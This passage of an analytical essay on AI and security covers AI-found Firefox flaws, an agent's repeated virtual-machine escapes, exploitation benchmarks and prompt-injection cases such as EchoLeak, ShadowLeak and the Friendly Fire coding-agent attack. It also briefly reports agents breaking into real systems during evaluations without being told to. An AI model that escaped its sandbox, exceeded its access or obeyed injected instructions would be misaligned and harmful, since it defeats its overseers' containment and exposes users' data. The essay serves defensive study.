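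The rate has probably fallen to around half its April peak, but it is still several times the 2025 rate, and the jump from 77 to 167 in October doesn't suggest that flaws are running out. A falling count could mean either that fewer flaws remain or that people are searching less. In May Mozilla was mostly scanning parts of the code that its staff and automated signals had picked out, and it said it had not yet found all the flaws. In November, after nine months of intensive scanning by Mozilla, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

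### Dense or sparse

Security researchers have long disagreed about whether flaws in large programs are dense or sparse. Suppose a program's flaws are all equally easy to find, defenders have fixed 400 of them, and an attacker has independently found one in the original program. If the program started with 500 flaws, there is an 80% chance that the defenders have already fixed the one the attacker found. If it started with 40,000, the chance is 1%, and the defenders' work has made almost no difference to this attacker.

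Even the sparse case is less comfortable than it looks. An attacker who had found five flaws in the smaller pool would still have at least one of them left with probability

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

If the defenders had removed 99% of the flaws, this would fall to about 5%. Defenders therefore need to find nearly all of the flaws, and most of the benefit comes from removing the last of them.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks that the browser's flaws can run out. In his words, "the defects are finite". He argues that attackers had an advantage when they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that the defenders' automated tools would never find. Mozilla's team has found no category of flaw that human experts can find and Mythos Preview cannot. If machines can find everything that experts can, both sides can find flaws with little effort, and attackers lose that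 advantage. Stronger models might still find flaws beyond human understanding, but Holley doubts it, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite researcher could not have found.

Hardly anyone would dispute that last statement, since a program of limited length has a limited number of flaws. But the argument works only if that number is small compared with the rate at which defenders can find and fix them. The evidence about Mythos Preview is also weaker than it sounds, because Mozilla could only compare the model with flaws that somebody had found. Flaws that both the experts and the model miss would not show up in the comparison. The 81 flaws that OpenAI reported may include some of these, and may also come from newer code or from areas that Mozilla had not yet scanned.

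In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can make the patches and get them to users quickly. This requirement is separate from Holley's, because defenders could find every flaw in a program and still lose if most people kept running the old version.

### Two older studies

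Long before language models, two studies tried to measure whether a program's flaws run out. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) used a NIST database of published vulnerabilities to test whether people found fewer flaws over time, both in four operating systems and among flaws that had entered software in the same year. If the flaws were running out, the rate of discovery should have dropped, but Rescorla could not rule out that it had stayed constant for years.

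He concluded that searching for flaws and announcing them could do more harm than good if the pool of flaws is very large and many users are slow to update. In a very large pool, the flaw a defender finds is probably not one that an attacker was about to find, so fixing it prevents few attacks. But publishing the fix reveals the flaw to every attacker while many users are still running the old version.

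Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority, over seven and a half years. They traced each of 140 vulnerabilities through the source code to the release that introduced it, and found that 62% were already present in the first version they studied. People reported these old flaws less and less often. The decline was statistically significant but slow, since the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years.

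The OpenBSD study seems the better guide to whether searching can use up the flaws in a fixed body of code, because it dated the flaws from the code itself, so new flaws could not hide a decline in old ones. But it covers one small, carefully written system. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, which matters even more now that one new model can multiply that effort within weeks. Mozilla's release counts do not separate flaws in old code from flaws in new code, so they could rise while the number of old flaws remaining was falling.

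### Estimating what is left from overlap

Researchers can estimate the size of the pool of flaws without waiting years, using a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose two teams search the same version of a program. The first finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 100, or 20%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the program, it found about 20% of all of them. Its 80 flaws are then a fifth of the total, which must be about 400:

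N ≈ (100 × 80) / 20 = 400.

The teams have found 160 different flaws, so about 240 remain. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the same calculation would give

N ≈ (100 × 80) / 2 = 4,000,

and more than 3,800 would remain. The lists are just as long in both cases, and only the overlap distinguishes a program that is nearly half searched from one that the teams have barely touched. Small overlaps make for rough estimates, though. With one more flaw in common, the 4,000 would drop to about 2,700.

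The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Real flaws differ enormously. Imagine a program with 100 easy flaws, each of which a search has a 60% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. Each team would find about 78 flaws, of which about 36 would be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula would then give

N ≈ (78 × 78) / 36.4 ≈ 167,

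when the true number is 1,000. Both teams keep finding the easy flaws, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Two AI models with similar training would probably have this problem, because they are likely to miss the same things. The bias can also go the other way. If the teams divide the program between them, or the second avoids areas the first has covered, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

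The formula cannot be applied to the published Firefox figures. Mozilla fixed most of the flaws Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148, before the Mythos search, so Mythos had little chance of finding them again. OpenAI's figure of 81 counts only new flaws and leaves out any that GPT-6 Cyber found but Mozilla already knew about, which are the overlap the formula needs. In a useful test, two very different models would search the same unchanged version of Firefox, and the testers would publish both full lists, or at least their lengths and the number of flaws in common. I would treat the result as a minimum because of the models' shared blind spots.

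### New code and new flaws

Firefox also keeps changing, and new code brings new flaws. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month, and each month they find and fix a fifth of all the flaws present. Whether Firefox started with 500 flaws or 5,000, the total would settle at 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. If they fixed two fifths a month, it would settle at 25. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a program that keeps changing never quite runs out of flaws, though the number left could become small.

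Mozilla is trying to reduce both numbers. In May it planned to have its system scan each change as developers add it to the code, and Antipov reports that by October it was checking new changes for flaws. Writing new components in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, also avoids some very common kinds of flaw. But Mozilla says that if AI writes more of the code and people can no longer understand it, flaws may multiply at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Holley's argument depends on people remaining able to reason about Firefox.

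### The delay between a fix and its installation

Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. An attacker who compares the old code with the new may work out what was wrong and attack people who have not yet updated. Engineers call this patch-gapping. It used to take considerable skill and speed, but Antipov reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found and Mozilla fixed.

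Publishing more fixes also gives attackers more hints about flaws in copies that haven't been updated. A user who always updated two weeks late would have been missing 10 to 15 published fixes at any moment at the 2025 rate, and about 200 at the April 2026 rate. This is a modern form of Rescorla's worry, and the obvious remedy is to shorten the delay.

Mozilla caused part of the delay itself. Its notice *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* reported that finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship, and added a slot for a small update in each week between major releases. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) then moved major releases to a two-week cycle from 1 September. Mozilla has also resumed withholding the tests that accompany a fix until the update is out, because they can reveal how to trigger the flaw.

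Mozilla's newest plan is to release fixes for sandbox escapes at different times from fixes for flaws that let an attacker run code inside the sandbox. Someone studying the latest fixes would then learn about only one of the two kinds of flaw an attack requires, and would have to find the other without that help. Mozilla has not said when this will start. The plan would do little for people who update months late, because both sets of fixes would be public by then. Mozilla also can't eliminate the delay before users get a fix, because a browser update needs several days of testing and users choose when to install it.

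### How many flaws attackers use

stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* lists 929 published Firefox vulnerabilities for 2026 up to mid-November, against 189 in 2025 and 190 in 2024. The new counting rule accounts for part of the rise. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts are a poor measure of security in any case, because software makers don't have to list flaws they discover themselves. A maker that searches hard and publishes everything will look worse than one that does neither.

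Attackers are known to have used very few of these flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks, and the latest Firefox entry shown on stack.watch dates from October 2024. In July 2026 Mozilla fixed two critical flaws that already had public exploit code, but it knew of no attacks that used them.

The proportions are similar across the software industry. The CVE catalogue gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 884 vulnerabilities whose exploitation first came to light that year. That is less than 2% of the number of new entries, though some of the 884 had been in the catalogue for years. Both counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and a careful attacker with a zero-day tries hard to avoid detection. VulnCheck also found that attackers had begun exploiting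 about 29% of the 884 on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. At that point, even users who installed every update immediately might have had no fix available.

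## A virtual machine that an agent escaped three times

The Firefox searches found hundreds of flaws but provided little evidence about how many an attacker could exploit. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits tested exploitation directly. He asked an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6-Cyber, to break out of the kind of virtual machine that many people use to contain their agents.

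### The three rounds

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) told the agent that it was in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the player must retrieve hidden data from a target system. To win, the agent had to escape the virtual machine and read a file. The virtual machine ran on Dinaburg's own Linux development machine.

A virtual machine has to share some things with its host to be useful. In this common setup, part of the host's kernel called KVM runs the virtual machine's instructions on the real processor, and an ordinary program called QEMU simulates devices such as its disks and screen. Programs inside the virtual machine interact with both, so a flaw in either may let them escape.

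About an hour into the first round, the host froze. The agent had found that the host's kernel had a flaw called Januscape, which had become public a few weeks earlier. There was no public exploit, so the agent wrote one, but the exploit crashed the host before the agent could read the file. Dinaburg counts this as an escape because he has no doubt that a revised version would have worked. He may be right, but he updated the kernel and moved on, so the experiment produced two completed escapes and one crash. The crash was still a failure of the sandbox, because nothing inside a virtual machine should be able to stop the host.

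For the second round, Dinaburg installed the newest kernel offered by his Linux distribution, Debian 12, an older version that still gets security fixes. A distribution gathers software from many independent projects and sends its users updates. But Debian 12's copy of libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access, lacked two fixes that libslirp's developers had already published. One repaired a vulnerability listed in the CVE catalogue, and the other was an ordinary bug fix with no CVE entry. The agent combined the two flaws to read and change the host's memory, and escaped.

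Dinaburg then built QEMU and libslirp from their latest source code, leaving out every feature he didn't need. This time the agent worked for about 12 hours, and several of its ideas failed. It found a known flaw in the host's print server, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do, stopped it from completing an exploit. It also tried to read the host's memory through processor flaws, but the results were too unreliable to use. It then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries, and found three zero-days. One, a missing check in QEMU's memory handling, was still unfixed when Dinaburg published. The agent escaped again by combining these three with a fourth flaw, which kernel developers had fixed without recognizing it as a security problem.

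### What the rounds separate, and what updating did

The first round tested almost only exploitation. Other people had already found and described the flaw, so the agent had to notice that this host had it and then exploit it. The third round also required discovery, because nobody had reported three of the four flaws. The second round fell in between. Someone had already found and fixed both libslirp flaws, but one had no CVE entry marking it as a vulnerability, so the agent had to recognize from the fix that the flaw mattered for security.

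Updating helped. The new kernel removed the first flaw the agent had used, the new libslirp removed the next two, and by the third round the agent needed zero-days and many hours of work. But before that round, Dinaburg had installed every update his distribution offered and was still missing published fixes. Unlike Firefox users, he could not have shortened the delay by clicking "update" sooner. Distributions choose which fixes to copy into older versions partly by whether somebody has labelled them as security fixes, and the fixes for two of the flaws the agent used had no such label.

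Even the third round did not test a fully updated machine, because Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU and libslirp but kept the distribution's kernel. A newer kernel would have removed the fourth flaw. The agent would then have needed to find another, and it is unknown whether it could have.

Some other conditions also favoured the agent. It ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, because Dinaburg expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine. An agent confined from the start would have had to work out from inside what software the host was running, and it would have lost its work when the host froze. Dinaburg restarted the machine by hand so that the attempt could continue. He had also switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws such as Spectre, but this seems not to have mattered much, because the agent tried to use those flaws and failed.

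In this test, one person set up a single machine, and the agent had explicit orders to escape and hours to do it. The result refutes the claim that an ordinary virtual machine will always contain an agent, but estimating how often such machines would fail requires tests with many targets.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the largest public test of exploitation. It has 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites), and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has two hours to turn the input into an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a secret. A second AI system checks that the agent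 used the intended flaw.

The researchers first switched off the standard defences, such as loading a program at unpredictable memory addresses so that an attacker can't tell where anything is. They then reran the solved tasks with those defences on. The three most successful models did as follows:

| Model and defences | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
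|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 (5%) |
| GPT-5.5, off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13%) |
| GPT-5.5, on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 (2%) |
| GPT-5.4, off | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4, on | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 (0.3%) |

No other model solved more than 15 tasks, and none of those exploits worked against the defences. The percentages understate the models' skill somewhat, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The time limit also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

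These rates are much lower than Dinaburg's result might suggest, but they are rates per flaw, and an agent trying to escape can choose among flaws. Suppose a host has 20 known, unrepaired flaws, any one of which would be enough, and the agent has an independent 5% chance of exploiting each. Its chance of getting out is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

If updates remove all but two of the flaws, this falls to about 10%. The numbers are illustrative, and real escapes often need several flaws at once, but the drop suggests why updating is worthwhile even when some flaws remain.

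The agents also found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 69 further tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 90, by using a flaw other than the intended one. The agent often noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it had been given. In a few cases it decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues don't count these as successes, partly because the models may already have known about flaws in old versions of the software.

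The benchmark's results allow a rough check on the overlap formula from the Firefox discussion. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, with 91 in common, so the formula puts the number of exploitable flaws at about

(157 × 120) / 91 ≈ 207.

Agents exploited 239 once the other models and the six-hour runs were included, so the estimate was too low. We would expect that if both models tend to solve the same easy tasks.

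The scores have since risen a great deal. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym with its safeguards off, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's runs may have used different settings from those in May. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a similar test. Because older vulnerabilities may have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on that version. The drop is a good reason not to read the 100% as mastery, though the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Memorization is a poor explanation for the Januscape exploit, since no public version of it existed.

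A test by the security company Irregular is closer to Dinaburg's third round because it also involved finding unknown flaws in real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Its successful runs also cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both models.

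### Containers and simulated networks

Many agents run in a container instead of a virtual machine. A container keeps programs separate, but the programs all share the host's kernel, so it is usually a weaker barrier. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built a set of containers with deliberate weaknesses, including bad settings, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. They put each container inside a second sandbox with no known vulnerabilities, so an agent that escaped the container would still be confined. They later updated the paper to report that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the benchmark, meaning it did too well for the test to measure further progress.

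That is strong evidence against relying on a badly configured container, but little evidence about a well-configured one. Some companies don't rely on containers for security. The cloud company Vercel, which sells a sandbox for running code written by AI, offered hackers up to $50,000 for a critical flaw in it. The offer excluded container escapes that reached only the virtual machine outside the container, because Vercel doesn't treat the container as a security barrier.

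The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests a broader skill. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to take over one computer after another. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completed attacks on it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the first successes on 1 December.

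| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
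| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the Zero Energy results could not. GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs instead of 12 because, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated fault stopped the last one.

The first two ranges are small. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and a model that sets off alarms faces no consequences. The Zero Energy range removes some of these limitations. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulated research company with three separately managed groups of Windows computers, protected internal traffic and automatic detection software on its machines. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for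 GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy still had no security staff to respond to alerts. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection, which did not work well on simulated machines, and the systems lacked patches from September onward. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first capturing the outer computers. Zorz also notes that most companies don't have a small network with no real users, no cloud services and no neglected old systems. Some of these differences make the range easier to attack than a real network, but neglected old systems usually help attackers, so their absence might make it harder.

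### What stronger isolation would change

Dinaburg concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface to contain a capable agent. Even a simulated display adds to it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agrees. Virtual machines with fewer parts to attack might still work, such as Firecracker, which simulates only a handful of devices. Vercel, whose sandbox uses Firecracker, asked Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to break out of it. Kimi K3 mapped the parts of the kernel it could attack and followed several possible routes, but it did not escape. One failed attempt is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do with more time.

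A proof like seL4's could give more assurance than any number of failed attacks, but only for the code and configuration it covers. The seL4 flaw that exposed the kernel to a virtual machine was in a configuration the proof did not cover.

Even a flawless virtual machine would not be enough if the agent has a network connection. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that a program with unrestricted internet access does not need to escape to send out anything it can read. Vercel therefore also filters its sandbox's network traffic, so that programs inside can contact only approved servers.

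In October 2026 the security company AIR reported a flaw in this filter. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involved the checking of digital certificates, which servers use to prove their identity. It could let a program pass data to an outsider through an approved server, without the sandbox contacting the outsider directly. It did not let the program escape the virtual machine itself. By 13 October Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out.

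The bookkeeper's firm can't disconnect its agent, which has to read and send email, but it can limit the damage from an escape. If the virtual machine runs on a separate computer with no customer files and no credentials beyond the one mailbox token, an agent that gets out will find little to steal, even though the exploit is no harder. Dinaburg relied on the same principle when he ran his test on a machine that held nothing particularly important.

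### Ability and inclination

In Dinaburg's test, ExploitGym and the AISI ranges, people told the agents to carry out attacks. The results therefore show what the agents can do when asked. They are not good evidence that agents will break out on their own, because an agent able to escape might never try.

It matters less to someone choosing a sandbox, because the order to escape could come from someone other than the agent's owner, such as a user who wants to misuse the agent or a stranger using prompt injection. Then it matters whether the model refuses. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal safety filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, in 88% of cases before it had used any tools. But the researchers did not try to disguise their requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that do try to get around the safeguards,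 up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can usually try again. Attackers can also choose a different model, and according to Vercel, Kimi K3 has no effective safeguards against this kind of work.

There is some evidence that agents break out without being told to. Dinaburg got the idea for his test from OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had told them to escape. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so they did not need the skill that Dinaburg measured. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but by late September observers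 had not seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

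## Office assistants and coding agents taken over by what they read

Dinaburg's agent needed many hours and several flaws to escape its last virtual machine. Taking over someone else's agent can be much easier, because the attacker may only have to send it an email or change a file it will read. Researchers have been taking over commercial assistants this way since 2023. In 2026 an outsider used the method to tamper with a program that people then downloaded about 4,000 times.

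### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the bookkeeper's assistant summarizes an invoice, the harness joins the developer's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the text of the invoice into a single sequence. The model then calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

The first 500 tokens might be instructions and the next 300 the invoice, but the model processes all 800 in the same calculation. The software adds each token the model produces to the sequence and runs the model again, until the output forms an answer or a tool call. Any word in the invoice can therefore change the probability that the model produces a command to send an email.

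Developers can put markers around the invoice and train the model to ignore instructions between them. This helps, but the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the invoice. Suppose it still does so one time in a thousand. An attacker who sends the same invoice to 1,000 firms, with an independent chance at each, would succeed at least once with probability

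1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

Older software had a similar problem, and engineers solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's surname into a command, so a visitor can enter a "surname" that the database treats as part of the command. Engineers call this SQL injection and prevent it with parameterized queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever is in the blank as data, so no surname can change the command, and nobody has to recognize the malicious ones.

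A language model has no equivalent of the blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns engineers that there may never be a similar fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. David C fears that companies will repeat this history by building language models into most of their software before considering prompt injection.

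A better comparison, in David C's view, is the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the idea with a nearly true story about a compiler on a time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder and which the user had no right to change. Because the compiler could write there, it overwrote the company's billing records.

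Hardy's remedy was the capability, the kind of token that seL4 uses. The user would give the compiler a capability for a file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would use that capability for the debugging output and its own for the statistics. The bookkeeper's assistant is in the compiler's position when it reads a stranger's email while holding the bookkeeper's mailbox token. Hardy could rewrite the compiler to keep the user's authority separate from its own, but an agent's use of its authority depends on the model's output, which the stranger's email can influence. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

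### The first account of indirect injection

Early research on prompt injection dealt with people who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in material the model retrieves while working for someone else. They showed that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, would follow instructions in web page text that the person viewing the page could not see. They also steered code-completion tools through instructions in code the programmer had imported, and attacked test applications they had built on GPT-4.

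Greshake and colleagues anticipated much of what followed. They described email assistants that could collect personal data for an attacker, and messages that could spread from one assistant to another like a computer worm. They also noticed that attackers might not need to plan the details, because a model given only a goal could work out how to pursue it. Their demonstrations were individual examples, which show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

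They compared reading untrusted text with running untrusted code, which recalls Anderson's warning that the danger grows with the amount of programming a user can do. A sender can do very little to an email program that only displays messages, but once a language model acts on those messages, every sender can try to program the model in plain English.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on agents and security and found that most of the attacks required no inside knowledge of the target, only the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. This suggests that keeping an agent's design secret offers little protection. It doesn't show that most attempted attacks succeed, because researchers rarely publish the ones that fail.

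### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant material to the model's input. Because anyone can email an employee, that material can include text written by an outsider, even though only employees can ask Copilot questions.

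In January 2025 researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the email could come from any address and contained only text, with no malware. If the employee who received it later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, the model followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then sent those details to the sender when it tried to load an image from that address.

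Anything in the model's input could leak this way, including the conversation so far and any emails, documents and chats Copilot had retrieved. The outsider had to wait for the employee to use Copilot and could not download the company's files at will. EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click", which means only that the employee didn't have to open a link or approve anything.

Four protections failed:

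- A classifier that should have caught injected instructions missed the email, which read like a message to a person.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognize every way of writing one.
- A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites on request.
- Copilot normally names the material behind its answers, but the email's instructions stopped it from mentioning the email.

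The second and third failures are familiar to web engineers and have nothing to do with AI. If the browser rule had worked, data would have left only when an employee clicked a link. If the link filter had worked as well, data could not have left by this route, even though the model had followed a stranger's orders. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim spent about three months studying Copilot. The researchers worked on each protection until they got past it, which shows why multiplying the failure rates of separate protections can be misleading.

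The repair took five months. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the work on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a flaw, partly because Microsoft had to work out which of its teams should handle it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) mention in *EchoLeak* that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming outside material. This blocks the known route for sending data out, but it doesn't give the model a reliable way to tell the text of an email from an instruction.

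Microsoft and Aim both said they knew of no customer attacked through EchoLeak. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how bad an attack could be, so a flaw can score 9.3 without harming anyone. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was real.

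Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, thought it less novel because he had seen the same pattern in a dozen other products. He calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. The bookkeeper's assistant meets all three conditions, since it holds the firm's invoices, reads mail from strangers and sends email. An assistant that could only show its summary on the bookkeeper's screen would be much safer, provided the screen didn't load images from the internet.

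OpenAI's ChatGPT had a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak. It affected Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and, with the user's permission, their Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside website. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's computer and the employer's monitoring might not have recorded the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after receiving the report. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no evidence of public victims.

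### Agents that ran the code they were inspecting

Coding agents can do more damage than Copilot could, because they run commands on the user's machine. On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to check an open-source library for security problems, and the agents ran a program the researchers had hidden in it.

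AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. The researchers kept both agents in their standard configuration except for turning on an optional mode in which an AI classifier approves commands it classifies as safe and the user decides on the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this mode as a safer alternative to letting the agent run every command without approval.

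The researchers used a copy of geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates. They added a few files, including a program disguised as a harmless tool, and a note in the documentation recommending a security check that would start the program. When the user asked for a security review, the agents read the note, examined the files, concluded that the check was safe and part of the job, and ran it without asking for approval. A real attacker could then have done anything the user's account allowed.

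Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained injected instructions, neither found any.

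Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They stopped once the hidden program had run, and did not try to break out of a sandbox or reach other machines. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the tested setup had no sandbox between the program and the host, and that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. A user who manually approved each command would have had a chance to stop the attack, though people who approve hundreds of commands tend to stop reading them.

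Still, the assumption that an attacker could plant files in a public library is realistic. In the spring of 2026, attackers tampered with thousands of projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and with a popular package for training AI models. Asking an agent to check an update for such tampering would be a sensible precaution, but it would also trigger the attack.

AI Now concludes that no improvement to the models can remove the flaw, because they cannot reliably distinguish instructions from the material they are reading. A single attack fooled four models in the experiment, but results from four current models can't establish what later ones will do. Claude Code had also already detected a cruder instruction in another library, so detection sometimes works.

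Even separating instructions from data might not have been enough. The note in the documentation recommended a tool, as real documentation often does, and gave no order that conflicted with the user's request. A hurried human reviewer might have run the tool too. An agent that treated every word of the library as data could still have concluded that running the tool would help with the review. The agent's worst mistake was trusting a program from the source it was supposed to be checking. For that reason, AI Now's practical advice is more convincing than its prediction about models. It advises against letting an agent read untrusted material if that agent can also run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems.

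Other researchers have taken over coding agents. In May 2026 the security company Adversa used a prepared project folder to run code through four agents after one click from the user. A month later Tenet, another security company, planted a fake bug report in a service that collects software errors, and The Hacker News gives the attack's success rate as 85%. Tenet's headline refers to the agents of more than 100 companies, so the attack appears to have gone beyond a laboratory test. Constantin (2026) recounts in *AI agent security* that in July four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days.

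### Ordinary flaws in the harness

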